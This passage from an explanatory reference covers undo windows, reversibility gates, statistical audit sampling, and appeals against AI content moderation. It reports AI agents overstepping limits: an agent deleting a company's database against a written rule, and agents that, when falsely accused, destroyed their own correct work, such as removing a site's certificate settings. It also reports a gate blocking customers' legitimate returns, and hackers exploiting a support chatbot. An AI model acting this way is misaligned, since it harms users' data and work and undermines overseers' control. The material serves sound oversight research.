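| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and leaves it to a person | Removes the agent's change, keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and leaves it to a person | Stops and leaves it to a person |

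Restoring the saved copy, which is what most people mean by a backup, worked as intended. It also destroyed any legitimate work done since the copy was saved.

The database tests gave similar results. An agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and the standard undo deleted both. The database then matched its original state, so a test that only compared the states before and after would have passed. In Git, a version control system, a contributor saved new work on top of the agent's. The usual command for undoing the latest change then removed the contributor's entry from the project history and kept the agent's, although the contributor's file survived on disk.

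Waghmare and Sufi class a command that overwrites database records as irreversible because it takes effect at once, but they could restore a record when they had saved its old values first. The undo command checked whether anyone had changed the record since, and did nothing if so. Their scheme lets an organisation treat an action as restorable if the software confirms, before the action runs, that it has saved a copy. If the save fails, the stricter class applies. This works only for the organisation's own data, because a saved copy can't take back a payment or a disclosure.

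The copy also has to survive whatever destroys the original. Crane complains that Railway kept its ordinary backups in the same volume as the data. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter of its guide to running large services, points out that a system that synchronises several live copies will pass a mistaken deletion on to all of them. It adds that restoring data lost long ago usually means merging it with the current state, which makes recovery much more complicated. The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more later work an undo can destroy.

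### Gates that look for a way back

A gate can also use reversibility to decide what an agent may do. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built one that searches for a way to reverse each action before allowing it. POLAR relies on a handwritten list of which tools undo which others, and gives each step of the reversal a score. An exact reversal scores close to 1, a reversal with some loss, such as a cancellation fee, scores less, and a step that nobody can reverse scores 0. The weakest step sets the score for the whole sequence:

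score = min(score of step 1, score of step 2, …)

If the steps score 1, 0.99 and 0.81, the result is 0.81, which just passes POLAR's threshold of 0.80. A score of zero on any step blocks the action.

Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. With POLAR, the average task score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. The four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on the airline tasks, but stronger models often did worse, and one model's score fell by 0.24 on the shop tasks. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges of goods the shop had delivered, which customers are usually entitled to ask for.

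The search may have contributed little to the gains. In another test on the airline tasks, the researchers removed nearly every way of reversing an action from POLAR's list, so it refused almost any change. One model's score rose by 0.087 with this crude version and by 0.080 with the full one. The scores measured completed tasks, and nobody checked which blocked actions would have done harm.

Users often want irreversible actions. In the escalation rule, a permanent error raises L, the harm from a wrong approval, which is a reason to check more carefully but not to refuse. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents by letting them finish a task correctly, then falsely accusing them of causing a fault, with no way for them to check the claim. In one case, a manager blamed a website's security certificate. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that it had no replacement,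 but deleted the certificate's settings anyway and took the site off encrypted connections. Across 14 models, false accusations led agents to damage correct work in 12.5% to 60% of runs.

The researchers then tried three remedies on two of the models, each running in four different agent programs:

| Remedy | Runs in which the agent damaged correct work |
|---|---|
| None | 41.9% |
| A written rule requiring new evidence before any deletion or reversal | 13.2% |
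| A gate that holds irreversible actions until the agent cites such evidence or the user confirms again | 11.9% |
| The same gate, active only when the agent seems to be giving in or ignoring evidence | 10.8% |

The gate on irreversible actions cut the damage by about 72%, but the written rule alone cut it by about 69%. Most of the benefit seems to come from requiring evidence, and enforcing the rule added little on average. The test favours caution because every accusation was false. A gate that refused all corrections would have scored perfectly, but it would also block necessary corrections when the agent had broken something.

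However, averages are a poor guide to the value of enforcement. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database broke a written rule against destructive commands the user had not requested. A gate in the agent's own software might also have missed the deletion, because it would have had to recognise an ordinary-looking web request as dangerous. A delay at Railway applies to every request, including those from software Railway has never seen.

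### How long an undo window should be

An *undo window* is the time after a decision during which someone can still reverse its effects. It helps only if somebody notices the error before the window closes. Suppose that an unnoticed error is equally likely to come to light in any given hour, however long it has already gone unnoticed. Detection times then follow an exponential distribution. If the average time to notice is μ and the window lasts T, the chance of noticing in time is

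P = 1 − e^(−T/μ).

| Average time to notice | 48-hour window | 7-day window | 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 86% | 99.9% | about 100% |
| 7 days | 25% | 63% | 99% |
| 30 days | 6% | 21% | 63% |

In the first example in this reference, a model without a reviewer let through 200 harmful cases in every 100,000, and a careful reviewer reduced that to 40. If undoing a case prevents all of its harm, a 48-hour window for undoing decisions would leave 27 harmful cases when people take a day on average to notice errors, and 150 when they take a week. Whether the window works better than a careful reviewer therefore depends on how quickly people notice errors.

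A 48-hour window would have been ample for the PocketOS deletion. Google notes that people usually notice quickly when a whole database is suddenly emptied, but may take days to notice a gradual loss. In its study of 19 data recoveries, the hardest cases involved slow corruption or deletion that people discovered weeks or months after the faulty software went into use. A 48-hour window would have been almost no help in those cases.

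The average detection time can mislead when some errors surface quickly and others slowly. Suppose half of all errors surface in an hour on average and half in 30 days. The overall average is about 15 days, and the formula with that average predicts that a 48-hour window catches 12% of errors. The window actually catches 53%, nearly all of them obvious errors. Extending it to 14 days raises the true figure only to 69%, whereas the formula predicts a rise from 12% to 61%. An organisation should therefore estimate detection times separately for each kind of error. Some errors, such as certain unsafe prescription renewals, may never come to light.

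P depends only on the ratio of T to μ, so halving the time people take to notice raises P as much as doubling the window. Railway's email to administrators may therefore matter as much as the 48 hours, if someone reads it. Whoever notices the problem must still find a person with the authority to cancel. If that takes a day, a 48-hour window works like a 24-hour one, and the 86% in the table falls to 63%.

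The formula also assumes that no harm occurs while the window is open, which is true of a payment that the bank holds before sending. When a decision takes effect at once, as a seller's suspension does, the window prevents at most a share P of the harm.

### The value of waiting

Economists worked out the general case for delay while studying the environment. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers whether to develop land whose future value in its natural state is uncertain. Land left alone this year can still be developed next year, but development cannot be undone. Henry described a similar effect the same year. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD calls this *quasi-option value*, meaning the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value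 in Environmental Economics* (1997) examines how it relates to the option value that Dixit and Pindyck had identified in business investment.

Suppose a company can save 100 by deleting an old dataset, but there is a 5% chance that someone will need it, in which case losing it would cost 1,000. Deleting it today is worth 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 on average, so an ordinary cost-benefit test favours deletion. If the company instead waits a month, it spends 10 on storage and then knows for certain whether anyone needs the data. In 95% of cases it deletes the data and saves 90, and in the other 5% it keeps the data and saves nothing. The average is 85.5, so waiting is worth 35.5 more than deleting now.

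A month will rarely settle the question completely. If only a share d of the needs come to light in that time, waiting is worth

85.5 − 45.5 × (1 − d).

This is more than 50 when d is above about 0.22. With exponential detection times, the company should wait if needs surface in less than about 120 days on average. A short delay can be worthwhile even when information arrives quite slowly, if the possible loss is ten times the saving.

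Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not the development went ahead. That assumption may not hold for deletion, because people often discover that they need a file only when they can't open it. If the company leaves the dataset where it is and waits a month, it may learn nothing.

*Soft deletion* avoids this problem by hiding data from users while keeping it recoverable. Google treats it as the first layer of defence against accidental loss, ahead of backups and regular checks of the data. If people still need the data, they soon notice it is missing and complain, and the company can restore it. This interrupts their work, so for a live database, emailing users before hiding anything is less disruptive, though less certain to get a response.

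### What waiting costs

Like human review, an undo window delays correct decisions along with wrong ones. A company that discovers a stolen password has to cancel it immediately, because a 48-hour grace period would give the thief two more days of access.

Keeping data also carries a risk, because thieves can steal whatever the company has not yet destroyed. Google says a service must destroy data within a reasonable time after users delete it, so a soft deletion can't last indefinitely. Copies that software saves before risky actions need an expiry date for the same reason. Google's *Reliable Data Processing with Minimal Toil* describes two risks of automatic jobs. A job that removes data from accounts after 60 days of inactivity could remove every user's data if one value in its selection rule is wrong, and a job that the law requires can cause legal trouble if it runs late.

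These costs put a limit on how long a window should be. Let q be the share of decisions that are wrong, L the loss from each wrong decision that stands, and c the cost of keeping one decision open for a day. If the undo prevents the whole loss, the expected cost per decision is

c × T + q × L × e^(−T/μ).

Another day is worth adding as long as it prevents more loss than it costs. The total is lowest when

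T = μ × ln[q × L / (c × μ)],

or at zero if that result is negative. Suppose 0.2% of decisions are wrong, each costs 10,000 if it stands, and holding a decision open costs 1 a day. Without a window, the expected loss is 20 per decision.

| Average time to notice | Best window | Expected cost per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.0 days | 4.0 |
| 7 days | 7.3 days | 14.3 |
| 30 days | None | 20 |

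As errors take longer to surface, the best waiting window lengthens at first, then falls to zero. If errors take 30 days to surface on average, the first day of waiting prevents losses of only about 0.67 per decision and costs 1. If the loss were 100,000, a window of about 57 days would be worthwhile, but few customers would accept that for a payment or a prescription. When errors surface this slowly, an organisation will usually gain more by actively looking for them than by waiting. In this example, cutting the average from 30 days to 7 would make a week-long window worthwhile.

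## Checking a sample of automated decisions

When errors surface slowly, an organisation has to look for them. The usual method is an *audit sample*, a subset of automated decisions that people re-examine to estimate the error rate. In some workflows, checking these samples is now most of what people do. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) describes content moderation in which software decides nearly every case and people sample the decisions to estimate their quality.

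A random audit can estimate how often a gate makes the wrong decision and reveal changes in that rate, but it can't catch errors in the cases it leaves out.

### What 500 checks a day can find

Suppose a gate makes 100,000 decisions a day, 10 of them seriously wrong, and auditors re-examine 500 at random each day. They see one decision in 200, so on average they find one serious error every 20 days, during which about 200 occur.

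If the gate got worse, it would still make about 200 errors on average before the auditors found one. At 100 errors a day, that would take two days. To find one after about 20 errors, the auditors would have to check 5,000 decisions a day.

They may also be unlucky. The chance of finding nothing in the first 20 days is about 37%, so a clean record needs careful reading. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random checks all come back clean is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

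(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. The result is the *rule of three*, which puts the error rate below about 3/n after n checks without an error. The bank's figure of 600 clean payments comes from this rule, since 3/600 is 0.5%. A bound of 1 in 10,000 needs 30,000 clean checks, which would take these auditors 60 days. Their gate's true error rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, so they have only a 5% chance of finding no errors in that time.

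Real audits are often far smaller. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of research on AI benchmarks, reports a check of 200 of the 980,323 records discarded at one stage of screening. None of the 200 belonged in the survey. By the rule of three, up to 1.5% of the discarded records, or about 14,700, could still belong. The paper describes this only as a limited check. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), two experts reviewed a language model's decisions about clinical trial documents. They confirmed all 24 decisions chosen at random and 35 of the 40 in which the model had least confidence. The paper presents this as a sign of accuracy comparable to fully manual work, but finding no errors in 24 random checks is compatible with an error rate of nearly 12%.

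When auditors do find errors, they can calculate which true error rates are reasonably consistent with that number. This method gave the earlier range of roughly 9% to 30% for Anthropic's 9 misses in 52 cases. Halving the width of such a range takes about four times as many cases, and estimating the rate to within two percentage points either way would have taken about 1,400 cases.

All of this assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. If they recognise only a share s, then n clean checks put the error rate below 3/(n × s). If auditors noticed only 13.6% of errors, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked, they would need about 220,000 clean checks to support a bound of 1 in 10,000.

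### Choosing which decisions to check

The arithmetic also requires a random sample, which is easy to get wrong. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), an author re-checked a tenth of an AI judge's verdicts by taking the first rows of each file. One file turned out not to be in random order, with five of its seven true positives in the first 22 rows. The paper discloses the problem, but the perfect agreement between author and judge on those rows is weak evidence of agreement on the rest.

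Auditors can favour risky cases as long as they know each case's chance of selection. In *stratified sampling*, they divide the decisions into groups, draw a random sample from each, and scale the results back up:

estimated errors = sum over groups of (errors found ÷ share of the group checked)

*Risk-weighted sampling* does the same case by case. A case that had a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts as 50 cases.

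Suppose a risk score flags 5,000 of the gate's 100,000 daily decisions, and these contain 8 of the 10 serious errors. The right-hand column shows how far, after 100 days of auditing, the estimated number of serious errors per day would typically be from the true figure of 10.

| How auditors split 500 daily checks | Average wait to find an error | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 20 days | 4.5 |
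| 400 high-risk, 100 others | 1.6 days | 4.5 |
| 157 high-risk, 343 others | 4 days | 2.8 |

The second plan finds about 13 times as many errors as the first, but it does not estimate the total number of errors any more accurately. Each of the 100 ordinary decisions it samples represents 950, so one error among them adds 950 to that day's estimate. An organisation that wants to catch and fix problems should favour the second plan, while one that has to report an error rate should favour the third.

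The third split requires a rough idea of where the errors are, which a first round of auditing can provide. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes an audit of LinkedIn records that the AI model Qwen had labelled. After 350 records, there were an estimated 22 or so missed cases for every false positive, so the method recommended checking records that Qwen had not flagged in the next round. After an extra rule removed many of the misses, it recommended checking both flagged and unflagged records.

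Auditors who oversample hard cases can badly misjudge accuracy if they don't reweight the results to represent all the decisions. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports that one group of an AI grader's positive verdicts was right 67% of the time in a sample of hard cases and 96% (23 of 24) in a representative sample.

An audit that samples equally from categories of different sizes can misstate overall accuracy. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) checked 1,000 posts that the social network Bluesky had labelled as harmful or adult, about 111 from each of nine categories, and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. The "porn" label, which was right every time in the sample, makes up about 7.2 million of the 10.2 million labels in those categories, while the "rude" label, right about half the time, makes up 220,000.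 Weighting the categories by size raises the agreement rate to about 95%.

Neither percentage covers the posts that Bluesky missed. To estimate those, Singh and colleagues drew another 1,000 posts at random from the whole network. They judged 27 harmful, and Bluesky had labelled 6 of those (22%). With so few harmful posts, the true share could be anywhere from about 11% to 41%. They also searched for unlabelled images that resembled labelled ones, and found 36 harmful posts among 336. The image classifier had scored 22 of those 36 just below the cut-off. A search like this can't give an error rate, but engineers can use it to find what to fix.

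Pinterest runs a risk-weighted audit every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give each post a sampling weight:

weight = views × (risk score^γ + ε)

The exponent γ controls how strongly the sampling favours risky posts, and the small constant ε gives every post some chance of being selected, even those with almost no apparent risk. With γ at 1, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. In a simulation, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, but raising it to 4 made the interval nearly three times as wide as at 1, because a few low-risk posts had very large weights.

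Weighting an audit sample by risk works least well when the gate assigns high confidence to a wrong decision. If the same model produces both the decisions and the risk scores, auditors will rarely see the harmful cases it scored as safe.

### Passing a batch and noticing a change

An audit can protect cases outside the sample if the decisions have not yet taken effect. In *acceptance sampling*, a method from factory inspection, auditors check n decisions from a waiting batch and release the batch if they find no more than c errors. Otherwise they check all of it. A batch with error rate p passes with probability

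P = sum from k = 0 to c of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k decisions from n.

| Rule | Passes if 1% are wrong | Passes if 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check 300, allow no errors | 5% | 74% |
| Check 775, allow up to 3 | 5% | 99% |

Both rules stop most bad batches, but the one with the smaller sample also stops a quarter of the good ones. Neither rule is much use against rare, serious errors. A batch of 100,000 decisions with 10 such errors passes the first rule 97% of the time. The whole batch also has to wait for the auditors, so the method can't be used for a gate that acts immediately.

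For such a gate, auditors can at least watch for deterioration. They shouldn't run an ordinary significance test every day and stop when it looks bad, because with enough looks a false alarm becomes certain. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, build on a sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. The auditors keep a score that starts at 1. After each check they multiply it by

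(chance of this result if the gate has deteriorated) ÷ (chance of this result if it is fine),

and they raise the alarm when the score reaches 20. If the gate is fine, the chance of ever raising the alarm is at most 1/20, however often they look.

Suppose "fine" means 1 error in 10,000 and "deteriorated" means 1 in 1,000. Each error then multiplies the score by 10, and each clean check multiplies it by about 0.9991. Two errors within the first 1,790 or so checks raise the score to 20 and set off the alarm, as do three within about 4,340. But the score keeps falling while the error rate is fine, so a later deterioration takes longer to detect. After 20 clean days at 500 checks a day, the score is about 0.0001, and it would take six errors in quick succession to reach 20. Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging over tests that start at different times.

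They tested their methods on a language model that extracts facts such as housing problems and drug use from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators on 88% of 2,268 judgments, but agreement on individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. An audit that used earlier results to choose each new case increasingly checked the weak categories. In some experiments, 20 checks were enough to reach a conclusion, which is possible only when failures are common. They also warn that a gate can pass a weak audit because the auditors checked the wrong cases.

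Detecting small changes takes far more work. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 posts a day for each of three policy areas, which lets it detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5% in how often users see violating content. Splitting the results by country, language or product raises the chance of a false alarm. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if each group has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent groups have a 40% chance of producing at least one, and 100 groups have a 92% chance.

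### When the auditors are wrong

An auditor who sees the gate's decision may simply agree with it. In *blind double review*, two people judge each sampled case without seeing the gate's decision or each other's, and a third settles disagreements. Meta's *Prevalence*, which explains how the company estimates the share of views that go to violating content, describes a similar use of a second reviewer and a tiebreaker.

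One auditor is rarely enough. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, 30 reviewers judged whether patients had suffered harm from their medical care. A statistical model estimated that the least sensitive reviewer recognised 6% of the true cases and the most sensitive 93%, with an average of 65%. If two average reviewers erred independently, at least one of them would recognise 88%. The same reviewers cleared only 82% of the cases without such harm on average, and for a rare error this matters more. Dobi and colleagues give the relation:

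measured rate = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Here θ is the true error rate, r is the share of errors that the auditors recognise, and f is the share of correct decisions that they wrongly call errors. For the gate with 1 serious error in 10,000 decisions, auditors who recognise every error but wrongly fault 1 correct decision in 1,000 would report about 11 errors in 10,000. Solving for θ removes the bias:

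θ = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

But this works only if the auditors know the false alarm rate, f, very accurately, and measuring a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes thousands of cases with known answers. Carefully rechecking everything they flag is more practical. This removes false alarms, though it doesn't catch errors they missed.

Agreement percentages are a poor summary of such reviews. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) reports that two people judged 60 test cases without knowing the verdicts of an automated release gate, and agreed with it on 67% and 63% of them. *Cohen's kappa* adjusts for agreement that would arise by chance:

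κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement with the gate, corrected for chance, was 0.17 for the first person and 0 for the second. The gate had passed 40 of the 60 cases, so someone who passed nine in ten at random would agree with it 63% of the time. Some of the disagreement may arise because the gate checks the structure of answers, while people judge their content.

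The pattern of errors is often more useful than either figure because it can show what to fix. In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026), two people reviewed 60 answers without seeing an AI judge's verdicts. The judge had accepted no wrong answers but had rejected 10 of the 26 right ones, all because the wording, name or unit differed from the expected answer.

Blind review cannot remove errors that the auditors share with the gate. Agarwal and colleagues note that a platform's auditors usually work from the same rulebook and tools as the system they check. If the rulebook misstates the policy, the gate and the auditors will reach the same wrong answer. Missing context also makes audits less reliable. Singh and colleagues judged Bluesky replies without seeing the conversations around them, so some of their disagreements with Bluesky's moderators may be their own mistakes.

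Companies can also avoid the test altogether. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy of automated moderation but doesn't define "accuracy". Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform could count every decision as accurate unless a complaint overturned it, then improve its score by granting fewer complaints.

### Planted cases

Reviewers in a random audit spend nearly all their time on correct decisions. Airports have the same problem because few bags contain weapons, so some X-ray machines insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags and record whether the screener notices. An organisation can test a gate in the same way, by submitting cases it knows to be harmful and counting how many get through.

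If a gate catches all 300 planted harmful cases, the rule of three puts its miss rate on such cases below 1%, however rare they are in practice. If 2% of real cases are harmful in this way, the gate wrongly allows a harmful case in fewer than 1 in 5,000 decisions. A random audit would need 15,000 checks without finding a false allow to establish the same limit.

This holds only if the planted cases are as hard to recognise as the real ones. Claude Code's classifier missed 17% of one set of unauthorised actions and 81% of another, so a tester who had planted only the first kind would have greatly underestimated how often it missed the second. Planted cases also become less useful if developers adjust the gate until it passes them, because its score on those cases will rise even if it gets no better at anything else. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes a "golden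 set" of posts labelled by policy experts, which the company uses to compare AI moderators. Dobi and colleagues keep refreshing theirs.

Planted cases must also do no harm when the gate lets them through. A bank can send its fake fraudulent payments to an account it controls, and a software company can aim dangerous commands at a disposable copy of its database. The same cases are worth adding to the auditors' queue to measure r, the share of errors the auditors recognise.

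### Adding labels from a second model

A second AI model can grade every decision cheaply, but its grades contain errors of their own. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a small number of human labels to correct them. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version with an adjustable weight λ:

estimate = λ × (average model label on the unchecked cases) + average of (human label − λ × model label) on the checked cases

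Suppose the second model marks 3.4% of 100,000 decisions as wrong. People check another 1,000 chosen at random and find 20 errors, or 2%. The model marks 18 of those errors as wrong, along with 12 correct decisions, for a total of 30, or 3%. It overstates the error rate by one percentage point in this sample, so with λ set to 1, the corrected estimate is 3.4% − 1% = 2.4%.

This estimate is about as precise as one from 1,400 human labels alone. The best λ here is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 2.2% and the precision of about 2,100 labels. With a very large number of model labels, the best λ multiplies the value of each human label by

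1 ÷ (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the human and model labels, here about 0.73. A weakly correlated model barely helps. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 predicted which of two AI answers people would prefer and was right 68% of the time. The correlation was only 0.18, so its labels would make 1,000 human ones worth about 1,034.

With λ at 1, a poor model can make the estimate less precise than one from the human labels alone. In the example, that would happen if the model disagreed with people on more than about 20 cases in 1,000, roughly the number of real errors, and it disagrees on 14. The model therefore has to be more accurate when errors are rarer.

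The method's main strength is that a bad model makes the result less precise but does not bias it, provided people check a random sample. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested this for a related method, with human audit rates of 5% to 15%. Its guarantees held in simulations where all the AI judges were biased in the same direction, where they made nearly the same mistakes, and where they all failed on the same 8% of cases. People have to keep checking, though. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates on one agent's work do not in general carry over to another's, so a correction measured last year may be wrong for this year's gate.

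The method is of little use for finding very rare errors. If 1 decision in 10,000 is wrong, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including an error. If the second model misses the same kinds of errors as the gate, people have to find those errors without its help.

### Cases that the gate blocked

Auditors can often tell from the file whether a decision was right. In other workflows, they can tell only from later events, such as a borrower stopping repayments or a customer disputing a payment. An organisation sees those events only for the cases its gate allowed, not for the ones it blocked. This is called the *selective labels problem*. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised it for machine learning in 2017, but medical researchers had long studied a similar problem. If doctors order a definitive test only for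 patients who look ill, nobody learns how many of the others had the disease.

Bail decisions are the standard example. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains that a court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. The outcomes of released defendants who look similar on paper are an unreliable substitute, because the judge may have noticed something that the records leave out. In that case, the released defendants were less likely to miss a hearing than the ones who were jailed.

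An automatic gate removes that difficulty if the organisation keeps all the model's inputs, but it creates a worse one. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the usual statistical corrections assume every case has some chance of producing an outcome. That can hold when judges disagree about similar defendants, but not when a gate blocks every case above a fixed cut-off. If the gate always blocks a certain kind of honest customer, those customers never produce the data that would show the mistake, and a new model trained on the outcomes will learn nothing about them.

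In this reference's first example, the gate allows 95,260 of 100,000 cases. Only 200 of the allowed cases are harmful, so the outcome data suggest an error rate of 0.2%. But 2,940 of the 4,740 blocked cases are harmless, and the outcome data don't show those errors. Appeals reveal some of them, but the people who appeal are a biased sample. A random audit of 500 decisions would include only about 24 blocked cases, so blocked cases need a separate audit.

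American states have checked samples of both payments and refusals of unemployment benefits since August 2001. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, each state samples 360 to 480 payments a year and 150 refusals of each of three types: those based on past earnings, on how the job ended, and on continuing conditions such as looking for work. Investigators re-read the file and collect new evidence from claimants, employers and others. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) reports that between 9% and 19% of refusals over ten years were improper. These figures cover all refusals, regardless of how agencies made them, so they don't measure the accuracy of AI decisions, but the same design would suit any gate.

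The audit also shows where errors are concentrated. Nationally, 11% of refusals over past earnings in 2023 were improper. The rate was 6% among the two thirds that agencies had never recalculated, and 56% among a small group that they had recalculated without trying an alternative earnings period. Estimates for a single state are much less precise, since a rate of 11% based on 150 cases is uncertain by about five percentage points either way. In the 2024 audit, investigators also did not interview the claimant in 41% to 56% of refusals, depending on the type.

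No investigator can find out whether a rejected borrower would have repaid. An organisation can learn this most directly through *random pass-through*, in which the gate releases a small random share of the cases it would have blocked and the organisation watches what happens. If the gate releases 1 in 100, each released case represents 100 that it would have blocked.

Releasing a sample of blocked cases can be expensive. If the 4,740 blocked cases are payments, and the bank again loses 1,000 on each fraud it lets through and 50 on each honest payment it blocks, releasing 1% lets through about 47 payments, of which 18 are fraudulent. The frauds cost 18,000 and releasing the honest payments saves about 1,500, so the sample costs the bank roughly 16,500. Releasing only payments of 50 or less would keep the losses below 900, but the bank would learn nothing about larger payments.

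Random pass-through is acceptable when a wrong release does little harm, the organisation can reverse or absorb that harm, and someone monitors the released cases. A spam filter or a shop's fraud check on cheap goods can meet these conditions. A lender must be more careful, because a borrower who can't repay suffers too. Nobody should release a dangerous prescription or publish a password to test a gate. In such cases, specialists can re-examine a sample of the blocked files without seeing the gate's decision, and engineers can run a blocked command in an isolated copy of the system.

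## Appeals against automated content moderation

Audits find only a few of the cases that a gate wrongly blocked. The people affected know about many more, and an appeal lets them escalate their own cases, often with facts the model never had. Social media companies handle appeals on the largest scale, because their software removes posts and closes accounts by the million.

An appeal corrects an error only if the person complains and then wins. If a share c of wrongly blocked people complain and a share w of those win, the share of wrongful blocks that stand is

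1 − c × w.

If half of wrongly blocked users appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, 60% of the wrongful blocks stand. Better reviewers can raise the success rate but not the share of users who appeal, so in this example even perfect reviewers would leave half of the errors in place.

### How a user can lose an account

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, explained its penalties to the Oversight Board, a body it set up to review its moderation decisions. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) sets them out. Together with press reports on Meta's use of AI, it gives roughly this sequence:

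| Stage | What happens | Where a person may be absent |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software or another user flags a post or an account | Software can flag without any report |
| Decision | A reviewer judges whether the post or account breaks a rule | The reviewer may be a language model |
| Penalty | Meta removes the post and may add a strike, which lasts a year. Enough strikes close the account, and so can one "egregious" violation | Closure at the strike limit is automatic |
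| Notice | Meta tells the user which rule it applied | Many users say they never got an explanation |
| Appeal | Meta reconsiders | AI may handle this too |
| Deletion | Meta permanently deletes the account's data | A user who has lost an appeal may have no further review |

A user can therefore lose an account before anyone at Meta has looked at it.

Strikes also let small errors add up to a large one. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears disputes under EU law, describes one case in its *Transparency Report*. In December 2025, a Czech photographer of artistic nudes challenged Facebook's removal of a picture. The photographer had blurred the nipples, as Meta's rules require. The Centre sided with the photographer, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. Someone whose ordinary work resembles a violation will face the same mistake repeatedly. A user who considers each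 wrongful removal too minor to appeal may be collecting strikes that later close the account.

### Language models take over reviews at Meta

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would give AI more of this work. By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and the company aimed to automate 90% or more in some categories of violation by the end of the year. These figures come from the Financial Times, as cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026). Meta told the newspaper that the models find 10% more violations and make 13% fewer mistakes than its human reviewers. Some employees warned that the change was happening too fast and with too little oversight.

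A moderation system can make fewer errors overall and still wrongly penalise more users. Suppose human reviewers catch 2,000 violations, miss 700 and wrongly penalise 300 users, for a total of 1,000 errors. Models that catch 10% more violations find 2,200 and miss 500. If they make 13% fewer errors overall, the total is 870, so they wrongly penalise 370 users, 23% more than the human reviewers did. With other starting figures, the number of wrongly penalised users could fall. To rule out a rise, Meta would need to publish separate figures for missed violations and wrongful penalties, and explain how it decided what counted as an error.

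In July the New York Times reported on users who had lost accounts by mistake, and *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) recounts several of the cases. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. Meta flagged their accounts for deletion over fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta refused, telling her, "You cannot request another review of this decision."

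Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the Times intervened. Meta reinstated a third user, an influencer, then banned him again within days over copyright before reinstating him a second time. Overturning a decision does not change the software that made it, so the same user can be flagged again within a week unless the company also corrects the software or marks the account as cleared.

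Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the Times asked about. If so, the cases are not evidence that language models judge posts worse than people do. They are still evidence about appeals, because the Hansons' appeal did not help them, whichever tool banned their accounts. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. The petition shows that users feel strongly about the issue, but it does not measure how often Meta is wrong.

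A model that decides appeals may have the same blind spots as the model that made the original decision. If the first model misread a joke as a threat, the second will probably do the same unless it differs from the first or the user can add an explanation. An appeal can also give an account to the wrong person. Constantin writes that in May hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts. A support system that restores accounts on request has to distinguish a locked-out owner from a thief with a convincing story, so making appeals easier to win is not always an improvement.

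### Ninety minutes in October

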